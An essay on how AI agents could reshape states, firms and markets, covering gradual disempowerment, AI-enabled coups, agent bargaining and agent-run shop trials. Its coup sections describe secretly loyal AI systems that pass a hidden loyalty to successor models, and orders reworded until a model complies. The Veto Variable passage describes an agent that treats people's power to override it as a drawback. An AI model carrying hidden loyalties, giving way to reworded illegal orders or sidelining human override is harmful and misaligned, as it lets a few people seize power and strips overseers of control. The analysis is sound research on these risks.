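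States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that this need made states more inclusive. A state that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. A government also cannot treat the population it recruits from too badly, because its police and soldiers may refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. If AI systems did the policing, the government would no longer face either risk from its police, and it might use the same systems to detect protests early enough to prevent them.

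If AI systems drafted and interpreted statutes, the law could become too complicated for anyone to use without an AI system's help. The change could be hard to notice because ministers would still sign the bills. But they might depend on AI for advice about what to pass and even about what the law already was.

Explicit control needs implicit alignment, because a vote has no effect until someone acts on it. When a government loses an election, officials start taking instructions from the winner, and the loser would have trouble finding anyone to stop those officials. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep the vote and still lose their power. In this scenario, selective public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so governments delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would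 need to challenge those decisions, and the delegation becomes irreversible. A legislature that kept its own expert staff might interrupt this process.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state and the economy would correct each other. If a government taxed automated firms and paid everyone an income, for example, this would shift the burden to the state, and people would depend on it for their living just as it came to depend less on them. They also note that influence between the two can do harm, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes.

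### A state that no longer lives on wages

The fiscal part of this argument draws on countries that depend on oil revenue. In these "rentier states", the government can use oil money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. It collects little tax, so citizens have less leverage and less reason to take part in politics. Forethought expects something similar if governments raise most of their revenue from AI companies.

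Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in taxes, with $80 billion coming from wages and what wage-earners buy, and $20 billion from company profits. It then closes universities and locks up union leaders. People earn less, emigrate or hide their income, and revenue from wages and spending falls by a quarter, or $20 billion. If automation had already shifted the tax base so that only $20 billion came from wages and spending and $80 billion came from profits, the same fall of a quarter would lose the government only $5 billion. Repression would be cheaper, even though citizens resented it just as much.

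Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that competition between countries would also stop helping citizens. Countries have so far gained an advantage from a healthy and empowered population, but with advanced AI they might not.

A government that relied on three AI companies rather than its citizens for most of its revenue would have to keep those companies content, so they would gain much of the leverage that citizens lost. Resource wealth does not always undermine democracy, however. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Established institutions may survive a change in who pays for them, but Norway's example may not apply to institutions run by AI, because people still staffed Norway's.

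Workers' share of income in the United States has been falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58 percent in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal story by Justin Lahart. The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2 percent, up from an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. A different measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, put labour's share of output at 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues, using yet another measure, had described labour's share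 as stable at around 60 percent for over a century.

AI can explain only part of the decline, which began in the 1970s. Economists also blame globalisation, weaker unions, dominant "superstar" companies and lower taxes on capital. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told Lahart that AI could already be contributing by taking over tasks from highly paid people, which can lower salaries without eliminating jobs.

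Some of the fall in workers' share of income may come from how statisticians count it. Partners in law firms and hedge funds often take their pay as profits. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, by the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, adds that national income includes the rent homeowners would receive if they let their homes. Rental income grew by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 percent.

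These figures don't show how much of the government's revenue comes from people's work and how much from automated businesses, so they don't measure whom the government depends on. The direction of the trend fits the fiscal argument, but workers still receive about half of US income, which puts them in a very different position from citizens of an oil state.

### Would anyone keep power?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence gradually but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he points out that money no longer paid to workers has to go to someone else, by default the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore expects extreme inequality among people,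 with some of them still in control.

He makes a similar argument about the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and if their AI systems were truthful, they would get plenty of warning that they were about to lose power. They would also be few enough to agree on a way to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI systems do what people intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks the process would be gradual, so people could study it and respond as it unfolded.

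One answer to the point about capital is that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings today can keep earning, but after full automation she would have no other means of support.

Formal power can also outlast real power. British ministers govern in the name of a king who decides almost nothing, and heads of state and chief executives might end up in the same position. But the comparison supports Davidson's argument too, because kings were well aware that they were losing power, which they lost through civil war, revolution and the fear of more of both.

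Much depends on whom the ministry's AI agents serve. If they obey the minister personally, the minister keeps power and may gain a great deal more. If they serve the ministry as an institution, they may carry on its routines while one minister after another approves whatever they submit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this could happen even without competition between institutions. A single AI agent with a correctly specified goal of improving people's welfare could still find it rational to leave them with authority in name only, because their power to override it counts as a drawback. Davidson could reply that such an agent isn't aligned, so the disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means.

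In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors conceded that the paper has too little on how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover, and added that gradual disempowerment is interesting partly because it makes a takeover more likely. Whether the theory of gradual disempowerment or of sudden takeover is right matters less to a borrower or an ordinary voter than to a president, because people who hold no office and own little lose influence in both.

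### Staff who are loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* is about a few people taking power over everyone else. It assumes AI that can control robots and outperform top human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. The report's argument is about what would follow if AI took over most institutional work, which some people doubt will happen soon.

Forethought identifies three sources of danger. With singular loyalty, AI staff openly obey one leader, whereas a leader who relies on human staff has to earn and keep the allegiance of many people. With secret loyalty, AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. With exclusive access, a few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match, which they can use for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. One danger can lead to another. For instance, an executive with openly loyal AI engineers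 could have them build secretly loyal systems for other institutions.

Armies provide most of the historical evidence. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Davidson explains why in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight other soldiers, so each tries to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the coup succeeds. Afterwards they still need everyone else to keep the country running. In Ghana, according to Davidson, a military government became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

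Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robot soldiers would have whatever loyalties their makers and buyers gave them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys them in a hurry during an international crisis. They are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but not taught which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. Davidson believes that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but is not confident that the text rules it out.

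In a ministry, the same change could happen more slowly and look lawful for longer. A president might order departments to replace officials with AI agents that put presidential instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. Governments also have many powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, the finance ministry could audit every lender that supported the opposition and fine each one for real but trivial breaches. At present an official would have to draw up that list, and might leak it. Davidson calls it an executive coup when an elected leader removes the checks on his own power in this way. His fullest example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades. He thinks democracies have recently been much less robust to executive coups than to military ones.

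A chief executive can usually replace staff with less public argument than a president can. Forethought describes a leading AI developer that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management objects that these would reduce productivity. An executive could later order the system to give the next model a hidden loyalty, which may not break any law. Each model then passes the loyalty to its successor, until the army buys a model that has it. Human engineers would have had a chance to notice at every stage. Loyal AI staff at an ordinary lender might help its chief executive cheat borrowers or shareholders, but they could not give him influence over the army in this way because the army does not run on the lender's products.

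Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a plotter with a third of the army ought to lose to a government with two thirds. Davidson answered that the larger group wins only if its members know that they agree. He suggested that with AI forces, a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent if the other 90 percent were instructed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

A broader objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a seizure of power and so has reason to prevent it. Hadshar accepts this is a strong point, but she thinks events could move too fast, other crises could distract people, and high returns on capital could buy off those with the means to resist. Qureshi asked her why voters would give up rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote, but she thinks parties would choose candidates with the help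 of AI systems biased in favour of big technology companies. The candidates would compete to offer the best state handouts, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment.

No one has staged an AI-enabled coup, so these arguments rest on past coups and on reasoning about incentives. Davidson puts the likelihood of one at about 10 percent over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

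### A hundred chances to refuse

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether staff make up their minds separately. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, each of them refuses with a probability of 2 percent, and a single refusal stops it. The order goes through only if all 100 comply:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about 13 percent

Now replace the hundred people with 100 copies of one AI model that always decide alike. The copies make only one decision between them, so the order goes through with a probability of 98 percent. If five models that decide independently share the work, the probability falls to 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. Using several models helps, but they are still a much weaker check than a hundred people.

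These figures apply if everyone is needed, the leader asks only once and cannot replace a person who refuses, and people decide independently. But real people watch one another. If Singh is right about soldiers, most comply when they expect others to, so a hundred soldiers may make far fewer than a hundred separate decisions. The true figure for people could then be much higher than 13 percent. AI models from different suppliers may not decide independently either if their makers trained them in similar ways.

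Copies that decide alike can also protect people better than human staff do, because when the model refuses an order, every copy refuses. If the developer trained the model to refuse such orders 99 percent of the time, an order would have a 1 percent chance of going through. To match the hundred people, a single model would have to refuse about 87 percent of the time, and five independent models would each have to refuse about a third of the time.

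The advantage is even greater when an order needs only a few people to comply. Suppose ten out of 100 are enough, and each person has an 80 percent chance of refusing. On average 20 will comply, and the chance that at least ten will is more than 99 percent. With 100 copies of a model that also refuses 80 percent of the time, the order has only a 20 percent chance of being carried out. This case resembles a coup by a few battalions more closely than the first case did.

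But a leader whose order an AI model refuses can reword it and try again. Forethought worries that officers will use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to help them. If the model that refuses 87 percent of the time judged each rewording independently, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with a probability of about 75 percent. A human official who refuses remembers the request and can tell others, whereas an AI agent might do neither unless someone had set it up to record and report such requests.

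Correlated failure means that many AI agents make the same error, or obey the same bad order, because they run on the same model. It can also affect the checks between institutions. If the lender's compliance agents and the ministry's agents each miss an illegal fee 5 percent of the time, both miss it once in 400 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 20 if they run on one model and always have the same blind spots. Forethought raises a similar concern about armies, where weapons designed with one developer's AI might share security flaws, and officers who consult the same AI adviser might all receive a false report that a coup has succeeded. It offers these as possibilities and has no measurements of how alike such systems would be.

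### The state above the firm

When a company or a ministry replaces its staff with AI, it loses the employees who might have refused an improper order. This loss is more dangerous in a state, where the people in charge may also control the bodies that could correct them. If the lender's AI agents add the hidden fee, borrowers can sue, the ministry can fine the lender, and a court can order it to repay the money, even if nobody at the lender objects. If the ministry's agents fine only the opposition's supporters, the remedy has to come from another part of the same state, such as a court, the legislature or the voters at the next election. A president whose AI agents also staff the courts and the electoral commission could block all of these, and ordinarily no higher authority could overrule the president.

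The firm's position depends on the state being able to enforce its decisions, and states have not always been able to. Davidson mentions the "banana republics", where a US fruit company arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. On AXRP, Filan asked why modern arms manufacturers have never used the fighter planes they make to take power. Davidson knew of none that had, and he gave two reasons. The first is that the weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the army and committed to the rule of law. The second is that several companies supply the army, so they would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and if a single AI developer became dominant, it might not need to conspire with other companies.

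Forethought describes a scenario in which an AI company replaces all its employees, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make swarms of small drones and takes over the country. Davidson admits that a corporate coup is more speculative than other kinds of coup because it has so little precedent.

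A company could weaken the state's hold on it without any drones. An order to break up the company would have to pass through investigators, court clerks and police. If the government had replaced these people with the company's own AI agents, it would be relying on the company's products to enforce the law against the company. The lender has no such hold over the state, but a supplier that serves both the lender and the ministry might.

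## If AI makes bargaining cheap, are separate forms of governance still needed?

AI agents could also change institutions without replacing anyone in them, by lowering transaction costs (the costs of making and enforcing agreements). An influential theory in economics holds that firms, and perhaps governments, exist because these costs are high. If AI agents lower them enough, investors, borrowers and taxpayers might be able to arrange among themselves, more cheaply, what the lender and the ministry do now.

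### Why firms and governments exist

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because employing people under open-ended contracts is cheaper than negotiating every task separately. A lender, for example, hires a credit analyst instead of finding one for each application. But managers make more mistakes as a firm grows, so it expands only until doing one more task in-house costs as much as buying it from outside.

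AI may lower the cost of buying. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, and they expect firms to reconsider what they make and what they buy. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA that AI is already collapsing these costs.

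However, AI may also lower the cost of managing. Coase observed that most inventions change the costs of both bargaining and managing, and he thought the telephone would tend to make firms larger. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can write down knowledge that used to exist only in the heads of people on the spot, and can help decision-makers process far more information. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions to a branch office or an independent supplier. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that firms will shrink, but unevenly. A business that has invested heavily in a system it can use with only one partner still has reason to own that partner, which could otherwise raise its price later.

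In the essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond applies Coase's reasoning to governments. Private parties could build a road, but negotiating with everyone who has an interest in its route is impractical. Polluters could buy permission from everyone who breathes the air, but taxing polluters on the estimated harm takes much less bargaining. In this account, a government does certain jobs because doing them by contract would cost more, and the best size for a government changes when those costs change.

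Some evidence Hammond cites suggests that easier transactions can make governments bigger. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, as railways and telegraph lines spread across the country. The bureaucracy grew where the new lines made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. Simpler monitoring makes a large state easier to run, even though people may need one less when they can bargain easily.

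### Who should own a firm, and how many people must agree

Coase's theory explains why firms exist but not who should own them. Henry Hansmann took up that question in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Investors own most large companies, but farmers own many of the dairies that process their milk, and lawyers own law firms. Hansmann found that two such groups rarely share control. Ownership protects a group from the bad terms it might get dealing with the firm only by contract, but owners then have to make decisions together, which is harder if they want different things. A lender's shareholders mostly agree on wanting a higher share price. If borrowers and employees also had board seats, every decision about interest rates or pay would also be a dispute over who gets the money. Hansmann observed that worker-owned firms do best when the workers have similar jobs. Large German companies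 do seat employees' representatives beside those of shareholders, but the law requires them to.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what share of a group's members should have to agree before the group acts. Each member faces an external cost, which is the harm she expects from decisions others make without her consent. This cost falls as the required share rises, and it is zero at unanimity because she has a veto. She also bears part of the decision cost, the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the required share. The best rule minimises the sum of these two costs.

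Let x be the share of members who must agree, E(x) the external cost and D(x) the decision cost. Suppose that

E(x) = 100(1 − x)²

D(x) = cx²

where c stands for how expensive bargaining is. The sum is smallest when raising x a little further would add as much to the decision cost as it takes off the external cost:

2cx = 200(1 − x), so x = 100/(100 + c)

If c is 100, the group should require half its members to agree, and the total cost is 50. If AI agents bring c down to 25, the group should require four fifths, and the total cost falls to 20. If bargaining were free, the group should require unanimity. These functions are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but with other curves of the same general shape, the best threshold also rises as c falls.

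In the model, low bargaining costs might threaten the distinction between forms of governance. A contract needs the consent of everyone who signs it, whereas legislatures and shareholders' meetings usually decide by majority. As bargaining costs (c) approach zero, the case for letting a majority overrule anyone disappears, and contracts could replace both institutions.

But c also includes the cost of dealing with members who hold out for more. Buchanan and Tullock thought that agreement becomes especially costly near unanimity, because anyone whose consent is essential can demand a lot for it. Suppose that 75 of the original 100 came from contacting people and discussing terms, and the other 25 from holdouts. If AI made all the contact and discussion free, c would still be 25, and the best share would stay at four fifths.

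### Private providers of public services

Hammond expects cheaper transactions to move many government functions into private hands. In a later essay of *AI and Leviathan*, he gives the example of taxis, whose quality cities used to control through licences. Uber and Lyft connected riders to drivers directly and used ratings and tracking to control quality themselves. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. Hammond imagines AI arbitrators settling commercial disputes, insurers certifying that food and workplaces are safe, and neighbourhoods buying their own drones. By the late 2030s in his scenario, the federal government is little more than a set of contracts with competing suppliers.

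Hammond also thinks constitutional rights would speed up this shift. Suppose AI could detect lies almost perfectly. The Fifth Amendment would still stop the government from forcing suspects to incriminate themselves, but most private organisations are under no such restriction. American law forbids employers to demand a lie detector test, but he doubts that anyone could enforce the ban once employers could detect lies from a secret recording of an employee's face. The most intrusive monitoring would therefore move to companies.

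Hammond restated the argument in February 2026 on Forethought's *ForeCast*, whose episode notes use the phrase "privatising the nation-state". Forethought's newsletter describes the same conversation as about privatised alternatives to government functions. The two descriptions refer to different changes. A city that pays a company to inspect restaurants has replaced its own inspectors, but voters can still make it cancel the contract. If the state itself were privatised, voters would lose that power.

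The taxi example supports only the more modest claim. Uber took over much of the work of checking drivers, but New York later limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. Although the city had lost most of its influence over driver quality, it still had final authority over whether Uber could operate there.

### Companies with several kinds of owner

If Hansmann is right that disagreement is what limits ownership to one group, easier bargaining could lead to companies that several groups govern together. The lender might give votes to shareholders, borrowers and the towns where it does business, with an AI agent representing each voter.

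Such agents might find compromises that a human board with two million borrowers to consult would probably miss. Shahidi and colleagues describe a home-buying assistant that notices its user keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, though she never mentioned light or greenery. A borrower's agent might similarly learn that the borrower cares more about being able to skip a payment in a bad month than about a slightly lower interest rate. If shareholders would also rather allow skipped payments than lower the rate, both groups gain from that compromise.

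But AI also makes this arrangement less necessary. In Hansmann's theory, people benefit from owning a firm when contracts protect them poorly. If the borrower's agent can negotiate a loan contract that lets her skip a payment, she has less reason to want a vote. AI would make shared ownership both easier and less necessary, and the theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger. Existing shareholders would also have to agree to dilute their votes, which they have little reason to do unless a law requires it or they get something in return.

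### Direct deals among the people affected

A more radical possibility is that people affected by a decision could bargain with one another directly, without the company or the ministry. The idea comes from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a shortcut through a residential street saves a delivery company $6, and the fumes do harm that the residents value at $4. If the residents have a right to clean air, the company can pay them $5 and take the shortcut. If the company has a right to drive there, it still takes the shortcut, because the residents would pay at most $4 to stop it. If the residents valued the harm at $10, the truck would go around in both cases. The law affects who pays whom, but when bargaining costs nothing, the truck takes the same route whoever holds the right.

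It isn't worth negotiating with forty households over $6, so cities either allow trucks or ban them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, proposes that AI agents do the negotiating. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would broadcast a high price for diesel trucks, and each truck's agent would either pay or choose another road. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, the agents would drop the price to zero. When Krier lived in London, his neighbourhood closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shopkeepers. Under his scheme, taxi drivers could have paid to drive through.

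Krier also thinks that agents would help people who are now too scattered to bargain. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes a similar case for authors, whose agents could license each use of a work separately. It also warns that networks of such agents may create market failures of their own.

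Trials of agents that bargain are still small. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models did the buying and selling in a marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff. Sixty-nine employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with a budget of $100, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't notice they were losing out. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested whether agents could write contracts with one another and found that they performed poorly in asymmetric settings. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites research in which AI agents were more inclined than people to reach agreement, which made bargaining more efficient but possibly more unequal.

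These results count against one of Krier's replies about inequality. He expects good agents to become nearly free, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a negotiating agent, unlike a phone, competes with the one on the other side. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may spend more on it as the stakes rise. Krier also suggests public vouchers for agents, like public defenders, but giving every borrower an agent wouldn't make it as good as the lender's.

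### What cheap bargaining leaves unsettled

Before the family and the company can bargain over the truck, someone has to decide whether the family has a right to clean air or the company has a right to drive. Krier accepts that this is a constitutional choice that agents cannot make. The choice can also change the outcome, because what people will pay depends on what they have. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs the money now. People also tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. Krier would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics, so his scheme needs a legislature to be in place before bargaining begins.

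Holdouts are a harder problem. In Krier's example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every nearby homeowner to agree. He suggests that the homeowners form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same amount. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because entering a higher figure can make the deal fail but doesn't increase that homeowner's payment.

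That is true of most of the homeowners, but not of the one with the highest figure. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. If everyone must agree and receive the same amount, each has to get $60,000, so the developer pays $180,000. If the third homeowner enters $80,000, the total rises to $240,000. A developer willing to pay $300,000 will still accept, and the third homeowner gains $20,000 by lying. He loses the deal if the developer would pay at most $200,000, but holdouts already take that risk.

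Faster agents and more computing power won't remove this difficulty. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. This is because each side gains by misstating how much it values the item.

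Krier proposes two further safeguards. People who habitually name absurd prices would pay tax on them, so a homeowner who claimed her house was worth $10 million would pay property tax on that amount. Residents who blocked a project would have to compensate everyone who lost out as a result, such as tenants facing higher rents. Both safeguards might work, but only if people cannot refuse to pay, so his scheme needs something very like a government where voluntary bargaining fails.

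Some problems would remain even if everyone were honest. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI, which reduces other firms' sales because the workers have less to spend. As an illustration, suppose there are ten firms, and each one that automates saves $5 million but reduces spending by $8 million, spread evenly over all ten. A firm that automates loses only $0.8 million of its own sales, so it gains $4.2 million whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each loses $8 million in sales and ends up $3 million worse off. The firms could agree not to automate, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others kept it. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that even free negotiation would not overcome these incentives. A law could, because it also binds firms that would rather not sign an agreement.

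Deals also need enforcement. Software can hold the truck's payment until the truck has passed, but a factory owner who promises lower emissions for ten years may back out in the third. Krier says there must still be courts and a state that defines property and punishes crime. He wants the state to guarantee the framework and stop planning the details. He also raises the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that a ruler's promises are unreliable because no higher authority can enforce them. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage rulers from breaking promises, though an audit restrains a government only if someone can act on the findings.

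A deal may lack legitimacy even if everyone keeps it, because a person's influence in a market depends on what they can pay, whereas each citizen has one vote. Krier tries to keep both systems, with prices for matters such as delivery routes and equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But his example of the ugly building also concerns the character of a neighbourhood, and there he lets the developer buy consent. Someone has to decide which questions can be settled with money, and if that decision also went to the highest bidder, equal votes would not protect community values.

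The same question arises in a commons. In Törbel, an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture. If agents made grazing rights easy to trade, herders who needed cash might sell them to investors who owned no cows. The herders would then be the investors' tenants, and the commons would resemble a company. Ostrom's design principles rely on a boundary around the group, and easy trading makes that boundary harder to maintain.

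### More claims than courts can hear

The courts and regulators that would have to enforce these agreements may also receive far more claims. Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. In his scenario for 2032 to 2035, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which begin to sort cases by type and leave many to private arbitration. He offered this as informed speculation, and it is not based on figures from real courts.

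The closest evidence comes from hiring. Shahidi and colleagues cite research on job applications when AI lets people tailor them with almost no effort. Each applicant has reason to send more, but employers then have more to read and find it harder to pick the right person. The effort of writing a letter used to show that an applicant was serious. A reader of Krier's essay likewise replied to him that some transaction costs are useful because people who bear them reveal what they really want.

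Suppose 2,000 of the lender's two million borrowers, or one in a thousand, now complain to the ministry each year. If AI agents checked every statement and found something to complain about for one borrower in twenty, there would be 100,000 complaints. Many of these might be valid, since borrowers seldom spend an afternoon on paperwork to recover a wrong $15 fee. The ministry would learn much more about the lender but might be unable to act on most of it unless it used AI agents too.

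Charging for claims is one answer. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to charge for posting, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for visits. But access to a court is a right, and a fee high enough to deter a company's agents would shut out many borrowers. A deposit that the court returned for well-founded claims would do less harm, though some people couldn't afford even that.

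Arbitration has a different drawback. If courts are years behind, the lender can write an AI arbitrator into its loan contracts and offer borrowers a decision the same afternoon, which most would probably accept. But if the lender chooses the arbitrator and courts no longer have time to review its rulings, the final decision in disputes over these loans in practice passes from the state to a supplier that depends on the lender for business.

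### A state too strong or too weak

Hammond and Krier combined their concerns in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), written with Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration. The paper uses the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In their account, freedom requires a state strong enough to keep order and provide public services, and a society strong enough to restrain that state. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" and suppresses its people, while an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to protect them. The corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, the right balance differs from country to country, and new technology can upset that balance from outside.

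AI could make the state too strong by making it easier to watch people. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's 2022 recall of its self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs when the junction was empty. Police officers usually ignore this, but regulators could see every instance in the software and required Tesla to change it. If governments enforced every rule on people this strictly, citizens would lose the leniency that makes many badly written laws tolerable. The notes to Hammond's *ForeCast* interview call perfect enforcement of existing laws "effectively totalitarian". Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in strict enforcement, which would expose outdated laws and push legislators to repeal them.

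The state could also become too weak if companies and citizens adopted AI faster than it did. They could use AI to build financial structures that no inspector could follow, or generate more activity than officials could track. In 2023, Hammond thought liberal governments would become weaker overall, because constitutions limit their use of AI and private organisations adopt it sooner.

The same state could become too strong for a borrower and too weak for her lender. The finance ministry might see every payment the borrower makes and fine her automatically for a late tax return, while the lender's agents move its profits through a thousand short-lived companies. The image of a single corridor leaves out this case because it treats society as one side with one amount of power. The theory is also hard to test, since a stronger state and a weaker one would both fit it, so it is more useful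 as a list of dangers than as a forecast.

Bullock and colleagues take some hope from history. Industrialisation upset the balance too, and democracies adapted by introducing social insurance and formal collective bargaining. But they also cite research suggesting that governments had to adapt because factory work brought large numbers of people together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Cheap AI agents could help people organise, as Krier hopes, but protesters can't usefully threaten to strike if nobody needs their work.

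## How do organisations staffed by AI agents behave?

Real organisations in late 2026 are far less automated than the imaginary lender and ministry, which are run entirely by AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

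The effects on company results are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Research on programmers suggests that some of the gains are lost between writing code and releasing software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They proposed twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

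None of these figures measures how much of a government's work AI does, but that work can be as serious as fighting a war. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

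Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would expect AI to change what individuals produce faster than it changes what organisations achieve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what it can do. A lender whose agents can assess a loan in seconds may still need months to rewrite its procedures and satisfy its auditors. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It is much harder to check whether a lender is offering the right kinds of loan than whether a repayment schedule adds up, and institutions have to do both kinds of work.

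The argument about slow change applies best to existing organisations. A firm that starts out with AI agents has no staff to retrain, so it might avoid the slow transition. In September 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, a phone, banking and a browser, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson advises every major company to build a shadow copy of itself to find out how close replacement is, Fortune (2026) reports.

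### Shops run by agents

*Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-documented trial, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop lost money at first, and staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, the researchers switched to newer models, gave Claudius a customer database and better web search, and let it see what it had paid for each item, after which loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

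Adding procedures was among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. The prices and waiting times it quoted increased, but they were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists give an organisation a kind of memory.

Adding a boss helped much less. The researchers made a second agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive, to set targets and stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds, which cost the shop the whole sale. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots,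 which makes this a small, harmless case of correlated failure. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, did better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate.

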